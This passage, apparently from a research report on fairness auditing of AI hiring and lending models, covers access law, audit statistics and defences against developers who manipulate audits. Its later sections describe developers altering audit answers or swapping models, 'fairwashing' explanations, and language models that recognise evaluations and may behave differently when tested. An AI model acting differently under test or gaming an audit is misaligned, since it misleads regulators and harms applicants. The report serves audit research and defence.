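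| AI Act, Articles 10 and 74; bias duties for hiring tools from 2 December 2027 | Datasets and documents; source code as a last resort | National regulators or the AI Office | Article 78 |
| AI Act, Annex VII; relevant once the high-risk requirements apply | Trained model and its parameters, as a last resort | Notified body | Article 78; intellectual property law |
| AI Act, Article 92, in force | Access to a general-purpose model, including weights | Commission and its experts | Article 78; security checks on experts |
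| Digital Services Act, Article 40, in force | Platform data | Vetted researchers | Secure processing environments |
| AI Act, Article 55, in force, with the voluntary Code | Safety and security reports | AI Office | Adequate cybersecurity for the model |
| California SB 53, in force | Safety framework; incident reports | The public; the state | Redactions, with reasons |

No law in the table entitles a privately hired fairness auditor to a frontier model's weights. Among the fairness provisions, Annex VII comes closest, because a notified body checks compliance with Article 10 and could ask for a face-recognition system's weights to investigate bias. If that system ran on a frontier model, the wording seems to cover the frontier model's weights too. This situation is fairly unlikely, and the notified body would first have to exhaust every other reasonable method.

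Article 92 of the AI Act plainly covers frontier weights, but its purpose is to supervise general-purpose models, not to audit hiring tools. The Commission might still use it against discrimination, because a recital of the Act includes harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks that such models can pose. A model that marked down women's CVs for thousands of employers might qualify, though one employer's skewed shortlist almost certainly would not.

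None of these texts ranks fairness and security against each other. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, the effective conduct of audits, and public and national security, without ranking them. On narrower questions, Colorado puts trade secrets ahead of a rejected applicant's wish for a full explanation, and California puts security ahead of complete publication. The European rules on source code and parameters instead require the authority to try less intrusive evidence first, and allow it to demand more if that fails.

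The security duties also allow an audit that the developer has authorised. SB 53 concerns *unauthorised* transfer of weights, and Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity but does not prohibit inspecting the model. A developer that lets the Commission's experts examine the weights on its own well-guarded servers breaches neither. It would have difficulty showing that its security was adequate if it sent a copy to an auditor with a poorly protected laptop.

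## How much access a fairness audit needs

The law determines what access an auditor may request, but the access an audit needs depends on its purpose. One auditor may only want to find out whether a tool treats groups differently, while another may also want to explain why and help fix it. Much of the argument over black-box access is between people who have different purposes in mind.

### The dispute over black-box audits

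Casper and colleagues give five reasons why queries alone are not enough. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe.

An AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter, and will miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she gets all the historical data she can, from the company or through a regulator, and looks at how the system treated real people.

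This reply is strong when the goal is to find a disparity. Most fairness measures are averages over many people, so a fault triggered by one input in a million hardly changes them. The same fault could matter a great deal if it made a model explain how to build a weapon. But O'Neil's records count as outside-the-box access in Casper and colleagues' scheme, so she is defending more access than black-box queries alone provide. Such records also don't exist yet for a new or newly updated tool.

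Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. O'Neil says an auditor shouldn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good battery of tests. If a screener consistently treats men and women alike, for every employer and every year, applicants have little to complain about. But an auditor sees only some employers and years, and the result may not hold for others.

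On the other three points the two sides mostly agree about the facts. An auditor who can only query a system cannot study its parts separately, get reliable explanations of its decisions, or learn much about how to repair it. O'Neil accepts these limits but says that such work isn't the auditor's job. In her view, the auditor decides whether something is going wrong, and other people then find the cause and fix it. She adds that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find some, or to find only the fixable ones.

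This division of labour works well if the people who must fix the tool have the access they need. A bank that trained its own credit model already has the weights, so the auditor doesn't need them. It works less well for a vendor that rents a frontier model, because only the developer can look inside the model. Colorado's new law will also require somebody to explain decisions, even if that isn't the auditor's job. Asking the model for its reasons may not help. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers.

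One of Casper and colleagues' better arguments, which O'Neil does not answer, is that queries can reveal a fault but no finite number of them can prove its absence. They give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model treats both alike. An auditor could try the same test with an applicant's race, but the result would reassure people only if the model kept no internal trace of race, and experiments suggest that current language models usually keep one.

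### An audit that turned on outcome records

O'Neil mentions Black patients "in the case of Optum", a US health company. The best-known evidence in that case comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, which the researchers could compare with records of the patient's illnesses and costs. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The algorithm had learned to predict the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

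Queries would have been a poor way to find this bias. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so an auditor who submitted two patients identical except for race, one Black and one White, would have seen no difference. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have helped much either, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers needed a measure of health that was independent of the costs the algorithm was trained to predict. Equal opportunity needs a trustworthy Y for the same reason. The researchers could explain the bias because they knew the training target, and the obvious remedy was to choose a better one. This work required outside-the-box access, but not access to the algorithm's weights.

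### How many cases an auditor needs

An auditor with excellent records may still have too few of them. Suppose a screener selects 30% of men and 24% of women, a gap of six percentage points. For two groups of n people each, the margin of a 95% interval around the gap is approximately

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates. If the auditor wants a margin of two points, then

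n = 1.96² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.02² ≈ 3,770

So the auditor needs about 3,770 men and 3,770 women. These rates give an impact ratio of exactly 0.80, the four-fifths line. Even with samples of this size, the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.74 to 0.86, so the auditor could not say which side of the line the screener is on. Halving the margin of error to one percentage point takes four times as many people, or about 15,000 in each group.

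Small groups make this much harder. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor needs records of about 188,000 applicants to find 3,770 of its members. A very large comparison group helps because its selection rate can be estimated almost exactly, but the auditor still needs about 1,750 members of the small group, or about 88,000 applicants in all. For the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women in DCWP's worked example, the margin of error on the selection rate alone is roughly 23 percentage points.

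Groups also get small quickly when an auditor combines traits. If 12% of applicants are Black, half of those are women, and a fifth of those women are over 50, then Black women over 50 are only 1.2% of the total. An auditor who checks many such groups will find some gaps by chance. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 14 groups, this more than doubles the number of cases needed for the same margin.

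Permission to send queries can help an auditor a great deal, because the auditor can then invent applicants and match them in pairs. Seeing the weights does not add any applicants to the records. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to offer fictitious candidates a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, with an interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

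At the selection rates in the earlier example, an unpaired comparison would need about 167,000 people per group to reach the same precision. Paired comparisons are more precise because both candidates have the same qualifications, so differences in ability add no noise. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, and at that rate about 550 pairs are enough for a margin of error of two percentage points.

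Matched pairs have a narrower use than records, though. They show how a name affects a tool's treatment of an otherwise identical CV, but not how the tool treats real applicants whose schooling, postcodes and careers vary with race. A matched pair would have missed what Obermeyer and colleagues found.

### Trading access against data

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for less access with more data or computing power. They trained 1,650 small neural-network classifiers, each on its own randomly generated dataset with five inputs, one of them a yes-or-no sensitive attribute. They rewarded unfairness when training some classifiers and penalised it when training others, so that the demographic parity gaps varied widely.

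The auditor was another neural network, which estimated a classifier's gap from a batch of queries and the classifier's answers. Goyal and colleagues trained this network on 1,155 of the classifiers, whose true gaps they knew, and tested it on 253 others. They varied the number of queries in a batch (from 4 to 100), the size of the auditor's network (from 500 to 200,000 parameters), and the auditor's access to the classifier. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction, and then the classifier's three hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output.

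More queries reduced the auditor's average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that its network had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large network, the auditor did well from the predictions alone. This is roughly as expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so the main difficulty is having enough outputs. If an auditor subtracted one selection rate from the other, using 100 queries split evenly between groups with rates of 30% and 24%, the estimate of the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

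Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. To test this, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 similar classifiers and simulated a developer who answers some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. To make the false answers look plausible, they chose a nearby input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The auditor had to tell honest answers from false ones. The score was AUROC, the probability that the auditor rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

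The auditor scored about 0.50 with predictions alone, regardless of how many queries it sent or how large its network was. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With all of these, the auditor still averaged only about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost, and those details may not match the query the auditor sent.

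These results are good evidence about the logic of the two tasks but weaker evidence about any real tool. All the classifiers were tiny and learned from synthetic data. None was a language model, which reads free text and can behave differently when its instructions change. The auditor also learned from more than a thousand similar classifiers with known gaps, which a real auditor won't have.

Goyal and colleagues did use four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, in a further experiment on detecting lies. The auditor scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, slightly better than its 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. With the most data and full access, it averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. So an auditor who can see a model's internals may also draw conclusions that don't generalise.

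### The case for looking inside language models

The best argument for white-box access in a fairness audit comes from experiments on hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen real IT CVs, changing the names to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a plain setting, this instruction kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

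Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the race gap rose from 2 points to 11 when they added material about Meta. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference to the commercial models. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the bias in the Meta setting, but it returned when the models were also told to be highly selective.

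The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the reasoning never mentioned either. Even without names on the CVs, the models favoured those that listed an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those that listed Georgetown or Emory.

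Karvonen and Marks found all of this by sending queries. It counts against a lazy black-box audit that uses one simple prompt, but a more careful black-box audit would have found the same gaps. They needed the model's internals for the repair, which works in four steps:

1. Run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the suggested race, and average its internal activations for each set.
2. Subtract one average from the other, rescale the result, and treat it as the direction, u, in which the model represents race.
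3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. When the model later reads a CV, replace each activation v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u.

The last step gives every candidate's activation the same neutral value for race and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex, at every layer and every token (a word or part of a word).

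In four open-weight models, the edit typically brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also reduced the bias from college names, even though the race direction came from a separate synthetic dataset that didn't use colleges. That suggests the models were inferring race from the college, not just responding to its prestige. This would be hard to establish from queries alone. Most of the models performed almost as well after the edit, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White candidates and two sexes, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description.

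Other researchers have since found stronger evidence for the bias than for the fix. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used the same CV data and sent queries to seven models. A language model suggested which attributes might matter, and their program then altered each one and tested whether decisions changed. They found bias in favour of women in five models and in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names in five, without telling the program to look for either. The gaps were 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the earlier study, perhaps because the models reasoned before they answered. In a separate check, the program caught 34 of 40 biases that the researchers had secretly planted. This partly answers the complaint that black-box auditors must guess what to test, although the program still misses any bias involving an attribute the language model doesn't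 suggest. Arcuschin and colleagues say tracing the exact cause of a bias would take more than black-box access.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the edit itself. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which used a different method and smaller models, removed about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed. It would be premature for a regulator to require such edits, or to require white-box access so that an auditor could make them. A developer can edit its own model, and the auditor can repeat the queries to check whether the edit worked.

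### Equal decisions and unequal internals

Some models pass a behavioural test and still represent race internally, which is a stronger challenge to O'Neil. In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested the open-weight model Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, so a black-box auditor would have found nothing wrong.

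The average difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of this difference to the middle layers while the model processed approved applications from people with White-associated names. With the largest multiple, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Similar changes rarely turned a refusal into an approval. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect in the same test, although they were also smaller to begin with. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly reports that models can represent demographic groups differently even when behavioural tests detect no bias.

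It isn't obvious that anyone has been wronged in such a case, since the decisions were equal and no applicant can amplify the model's internal representation of their race. The finding matters because the equality may be fragile. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for instructions that would make the underwriter biased without openly asking it to discriminate. One successful prompt told the model to favour applicants whose names and regions resembled those of successful past borrowers. With that prompt, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. They also made the model biased by training fewer than 6,000 added parameters, which cost less than a dollar.

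A lender could write a similar prompt without meaning any harm. An auditor would detect the result from outside by testing the lender's actual prompt, but not by testing only the base model. White-box evidence is therefore most useful for judging whether a clean result is likely to hold after a change of prompt or further training, and for deciding how soon to repeat the audit.

Full access to a model's weights is of limited use for explaining individual decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann had this access and used sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a model's activations into recognisable concepts. They found no concepts that corresponded to race and couldn't say where the bias was.

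### Language models as auditors

AI auditors might change this balance if they could read weights directly. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested this with small neural networks that predicted whether patients would die within a month of a brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, so the right answers were known. For one network, Liu and Yang altered the training data as though many deaths of women farmers over 65 had gone unrecorded. These women made up about 4% of patients, and their predicted odds of death were roughly a fifth of those from an unbiased network.

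OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to find any group whose risk a neural network seemed to predict wrongly. It could run calculations, and had either the network's weights or only the ability to query it. It found the affected group of women in all six runs, three with the weights and three without, and identified the group's boundaries almost exactly. On an unbiased network, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none in three runs without. In a related test on networks with up to 38,401 weights, it recovered every relationship that Liu and Yang had planted, and access to the weights again gave no measurable benefit. It was much less reliable when it had the weights but could not run calculations.

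The experiment had only three runs, and its networks are tiny compared with a frontier model. An ordinary search program also found the group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70 and its designers knew what kind of group to look for. Still, the experiment supports O'Neil's position on finding disparities, and Liu and Yang point out that a vendor would not need to disclose its weights for such an audit.

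Repair did require the weights, and it went less well. In the runs where GPT-6 Astra could calculate, it corrected most of the error for the women when told which group to fix, but it also changed other patients' predictions more than the instructions allowed. A simple script did slightly better.

The successful audits also had a limit that more access to the network would not remove. GPT-6 Astra compared the women's predicted risk with the risk that their age, sex, occupation and other characteristics would separately imply, and reported the mismatch. Such a mismatch could mean that deaths went unrecorded, or that these women really do survive more often. An auditor can't tell which from the weights, because the network learned from the same faulty records, and would need reliable records of who died.

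## Audits of a developer or model that is trying to pass

An audit's error margins describe the system that answered the auditor's questions. If a different system assesses real applicants, even a precise result may not apply to them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* recounts that Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the offending ads. The regulators' search results were therefore a poor guide to what Japanese users were seeing.

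A hiring audit can fail in the same way if the developer alters some of its answers or shows the auditor a different model from the one it serves to customers. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently, without anyone at the company intending it.

### Altered answers

A developer often needs to change only a few answers. Suppose that the model's true gap on the test cases is d, that the auditor passes any gap up to ε, and that the smaller group has n people. One changed answer moves the gap by at most 1/n, so the developer must change at least

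(|d| − ε) × n

answers, rounded up. The screener in the earlier example selected 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, a gap of 0.15. To pass at a tolerance of 0.10, the vendor has to turn only five rejected women into selected ones. Small groups make cheating easier, just as they make honest measurement harder.

This calculation assumes that the developer can recognize the auditor's queries, work out each person's group, and override any answer. These assumptions are realistic when a regulator announces an audit in advance. The false answers are also hard to spot, since the auditor in Goyal and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance at detecting them from predictions alone.

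Knowing roughly what the answers should be helps an auditor catch a cheating developer, but only if the developer doesn't know what the auditor knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a developer who knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible can choose one that also shows no gap between groups. The proof assumes that at least one plausible set shows no gap, since otherwise the auditor could call the model unfair without testing it. A public benchmark therefore gives no protection against this kind of cheating.

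A private dataset can help an auditor detect cheating. The auditor might collect CVs that experienced recruiters have rated, keep them secret, and accuse the developer of cheating if the model's answers differ from the ratings by more than a tolerance τ. Let δ be the distance between the recruiters' ratings and the nearest set of answers with no gap between groups. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive the probability of catching a developer who changes as few answers as possible to pass. This probability is zero when δ is zero and approaches one as δ approaches τ. The formula assumes that all plausible models are equally likely and that an honest model always stays within τ of the ratings.

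The second assumption is awkward for a fairness audit. Detection works best when the recruiters' own ratings show a wide gap, because answers with no gap then look suspicious. But a vendor who had really removed the gap would look suspicious too.

Another defence hides the auditor's questions among many others. The protocol in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits*, called R²esPIR, has three steps:

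1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The developer runs its model on all of them and fixes the answers with a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that stops it from changing them later.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches those answers by *private information retrieval*, which lets someone look up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

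The auditor also includes *canaries*, cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer. A single false answer to a canary shows that the developer is cheating. The protocol is fast, taking about a tenth of a second per lookup in a one-gigabyte database.

The protocol's designers calculated how well this would work against a developer trying to hide half of its gap. For a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal records, the developer would have to alter 156 answers instead of 39 to hide that much of the racial gap. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the developer rises from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech model whose smaller group made up about 8% of cases, the chance rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

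Even the COMPAS improvement depends on how cautious the developer is. The candidate set was twice as large as the audit set, which doubles the number of altered answers without changing their share. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that the developer removes the whole gap to be safe. A developer willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could remove half the gap. It would then alter the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would catch it no more often.

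Auditors can also avoid queries by asking the developer for a dataset of its decisions, with noise or synthetic records to protect privacy. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because auditors who write their own queries may test the wrong population. In its example, a model trained on Californian incomes had a true gap of 0.01 between the sexes, but testing it on people from another state gave an average error of about 0.13. Using the developer's own data fixes that problem, but the auditor must trust the developer to label the records honestly.

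### Misleading explanations

A developer can also keep its decisions unchanged and lie about the reasons for them. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title term for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values, and showed how to automate the practice.

They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people who were to receive the explanation, its demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.13. Their program, LaundryML, then searched for short lists of if-then rules that minimised

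(1 − β) × disagreement with the real model + β × gap + λ × number of rules

A dishonest company can raise β to get an explanation that looks fairer. The best list agreed with the random forest on 91% of people but had a gap of only 0.058. On a reoffending dataset, the best list had a gap of 0.080 instead of 0.17 but agreed with the real model only 75% of the time.

The company could give an auditor such a list as a summary of how its model works. This would fool only an auditor who saw the list but not the decisions, because anyone with the decisions could calculate the 0.13 directly.

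A rejected applicant who sees only one decision is in a much weaker position. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such an applicant to someone turned away from a nightclub by a bouncer who objects to their skin colour but blames their white shoes. The person is wearing white shoes, and the explanation is consistent with the decision, so they cannot detect the lie from that one encounter.

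Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the same holds for any remote model that gives one decision and one explanation. The developer makes its real decision using age, for example. It then invents a rule that ignores age but gives this applicant the same result, and explains that rule instead. The proof assumes that the developer can invent a new rule for each person, and that the person cannot see the model or anyone else's result. This seriously limits rights to an explanation, including the one Colorado's new law will give rejected applicants.

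To detect a false explanation for a decision, a tester needs to find two people who are identical in every legitimate respect but receive different decisions. To find out how common such pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit records and swapped sensitive details between applicants. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status together changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They estimate that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. If the pairs are independent, these rates imply fewer, about 106 and 1,700.

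Tests of that size would be impractical for most individuals, especially if the service limits how many queries each person may send, but an auditor with permission to run matched pairs on the scale of Gao, Jiang and Yan's hiring study could manage them.

### Dishonest auditors

The defences so far also assume that the auditor is honest. One hospital or employer rarely has enough cases for an audit, so several organisations may need to pool their results. Honesty is then harder to guarantee, because an auditor secretly working for the developer can invent figures.

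*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes AUDITOPUS, a system designed to prevent this. Each auditor sends its own queries to the model and shares only four counts: how many people it tested in each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Adding up all the auditors' counts gives the overall gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions. In one test without a defence, two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones corrupted the totals enough to move a gap of −0.23 inside the tolerance of 0.05.

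AUDITOPUS splits the audit into rounds of 300 queries per auditor and compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's own earlier ones. It does not compare auditors with one another, because a hospital with unusual patients may honestly get unusual results. The system measures how many standard deviations the new counts lie from what the auditor's history predicts, takes the largest deviation, S, caps it at 8, and gives the new counts a weight of

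1 / (1 + S)²

Suppose a dishonest auditor first reports positive decisions for half of one group, and in the next round reports them for all 150 people it claims to have tested. The new rate is about 12 standard deviations from the auditor's history, so S reaches its cap and the new counts get a weight of 1/81.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. In the main experiment, the auditors examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The system reduced the average error in the gap from 0.158 with no defence to 0.034, a reduction of 78%, and cut the share of audits in which an unfair model passed from 97% to 3%. Taking the median of the auditors' results, a standard defence, left an average error of 0.135.

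On a second task, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labelled online comments as toxic, the average error fell by the same 78%, but borderline cases were still a problem. When the true gap was 0.060, just outside the tolerance, the model passed 78% of audits that had at least one dishonest auditor and half of the audits that had none. An auditor should probably treat a result that close to the tolerance as undecided.

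The dishonest auditors in these experiments readjusted their lies every round to cancel out the honest results, and this exposed them. An auditor that chose a false rate at the start and kept to it would look more consistent. Biswas and colleagues reply that such an auditor could not respond to the honest counts, but a colluding developer may know the true gap well enough to plan the lie in advance. The researchers also assume that the developer answers audit queries like any others, so AUDITOPUS does not protect against altered answers.

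### A different model after the audit

A developer can answer every question honestly and replace the model the next day. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) set a demanding standard to account for this, requiring the auditor's estimate of the gap to be within ε of the truth for every model the developer might switch to, as long as the new model repeats the original model's answers from the audit. The auditor can enforce that condition by asking the same questions again.

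Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show how hard this standard is to meet. They assume a finite set of possible inputs, yes-or-no decisions, two groups whose members the auditor can identify, and a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. The widest possible difference between the gaps of two models that both repeat the audited answers is then

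2 − (share of the first group tested + share of the second group tested)

Suppose there are 500 possible male applicants and 500 possible female applicants, and the auditor tests 50 of each. The range of possible gaps in selection rates then has a width of 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. If the screener selected equal numbers of the men and women tested, a later version could repeat all 100 answers, select the other 450 men and reject the other 450 women. The gap would be 0.9 in favour of men, and the reverse pattern would make it 0.9 in favour of women. To reduce the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to test 95% of each group. Choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help, because the auditor can't infer the untested answers from the tested ones.

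Real models have limited flexibility, so Godinot and colleagues also tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on three tabular datasets. The auditor saw 10% of each dataset. The more easily a type of model could fit arbitrary answers, the more room a developer had to cheat. The most accurate versions were mostly easy to audit, but a dishonest developer could usually choose a more flexible version and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

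None of these were language models. The theorem suggests that the guarantee would be close to worthless for a language model that screens CVs, because an auditor can test only a tiny share of all possible CVs. But the theorem describes the worst a developer could do. If a screener suddenly rejected nearly every woman, the rejections would soon show up in the employer's hiring records, so an auditor who keeps checking those records has much better protection than one who sends a single batch of queries.

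Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or a certification scheme. The case for certification looks stronger to the extent that the problem is developers swapping models after the audit, because an auditor could study the tested model's weights closely and still know nothing about its replacement.

Statistical tests can sometimes detect the replacement from outside. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to a commercial interface and to a trusted copy of the model it claimed to serve. If the two models are the same, answers from the interface should resemble the trusted answers as much as they resemble one another. The test therefore calculates

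average similarity within the first batch + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the batches

and checks whether the result is larger than chance would produce. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%. When they tried it on 31 commercial interfaces serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

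Providers often compress a model to save money, so a mismatch is not necessarily a sign of deception. Even so, an audit of the original may not describe the version in use. The test is easiest to run on open-weight models, because anyone can make the trusted copy. For a closed model, the auditor could save answers from the audit and compare them with answers collected later through customer accounts. The developer must not be able to link these accounts to the auditor, because it can send queries from a tester it recognises to the approved model.

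Small changes, such as Tripathy and Buckmann's light retraining, are harder to catch. A test that used general prompts might miss a change that affected only loan applications, so the prompts should resemble the decisions the auditor cares about. Even a perfect match would cover only the model, and a vendor could still change its instructions or cut-off.

### A model that recognises the test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. A model that can tell the difference might treat applicants more equally when a prompt looks like a fairness test than in ordinary use.

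There seems to be little direct evidence on whether that happens. Research on test recognition has concentrated on dangerous behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), for example, found the direction in which open-weight reasoning models represent being tested. Pushing the models' activations along it changed their willingness to comply with harmful requests, by different amounts in different models. This result may not hold for bias, because refusing a dangerous request and ranking two similar CVs are different tasks.

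The most suggestive result on bias comes from Karvonen and Marks, who found that the gaps between groups were small until the prompts became realistic. A model could produce this pattern by recognising the plain prompt as a test, or simply by responding to the added material or to the instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the same matched pairs of CVs in two settings, with equally detailed prompts that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the two CVs received different decisions in 5.8% of pairs, as they did with GPT-3.5-turbo in the hiring study, about 1,100 pairs in each setting would be enough to measure how much the gap between groups changes across settings, to within two percentage points. The experiment needs only black-box access, but it would be difficult to write prompts that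 differ in no other way.

Auditing records of real decisions largely avoids the problem of a developer or model trying to pass. If a model screened last year's applicants, the records show how it treated them in ordinary use.

### Internal access or proof of identity

If a developer might alter answers, the auditor needs proof that a fixed model produced each answer from the input the auditor sent. Attestation from a secure enclave or a zero-knowledge proof could provide this without revealing the weights. Access to the model's internals is of limited help, because Goyal and colleagues' auditor still missed many false answers with it, and a dishonest developer could falsify the internal values too.

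A developer that might switch models must prove that the deployed model is the one the auditor tested, and must keep proving it after the audit ends. A cryptographic commitment to the weights would let an auditor check this without holding a copy, provided that each later decision can also be tied to the committed model. For a hiring tool, the proof should also cover the vendor's instructions and cut-off. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier, but this would help only if the developer could not put an old identifier on a new model.

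Proof that the tested model is the deployed one does not help if the model recognises tests, because the same model can behave differently when it is being tested. An auditor then has some reason to ask for internal access, to suppress the model's representation of being tested and see whether the gap changes. For a tool already in use, the employer's records are a simpler place to start. The case for internal access is strongest before release, when no such records exist.

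## What catastrophic-risk controls withhold, and why

Before release, when the case for looking inside a model is strongest, few outsiders have any access to it. After release, developers still limit what customers can see and do, so their controls affect black-box audits as well as white-box ones. Some of these controls barely hinder fairness audits, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

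### Weights and fine-tuning

Developers guard weights because a thief can quickly remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model have withstood further training little better, and researchers have defeated leading ones by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

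*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), from the US research organisation RAND, provides a common yardstick for weight security. It defines five levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop: amateurs at level 1, professionals looking for easy targets at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, the routine operations of leading state hackers at level 4, and those hackers' top-priority operations at level 5. The 2025 version of Google's framework recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with a mass-casualty attack. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop most attackers other than states, which included a limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. That limit would hinder a thief far more than an auditor working on those servers, because a table of selection rates is tiny compared with a frontier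 model's weights.

There seems to be no public count of the thefts such measures have prevented. The case for them rests mostly on the consequences of a theft, since nobody can take back a stolen copy.

The controls prevent auditors from tracing a disparity to a mechanism inside the model. Karvonen and Marks edited race out of a model's activations, and Tripathy and Buckmann amplified it, but both interventions required open-weight models. Testing a similar open-weight model is a poor substitute for testing the closed one, because a result for one model may not hold for another. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, found a bias towards women in five of the seven models they tested.

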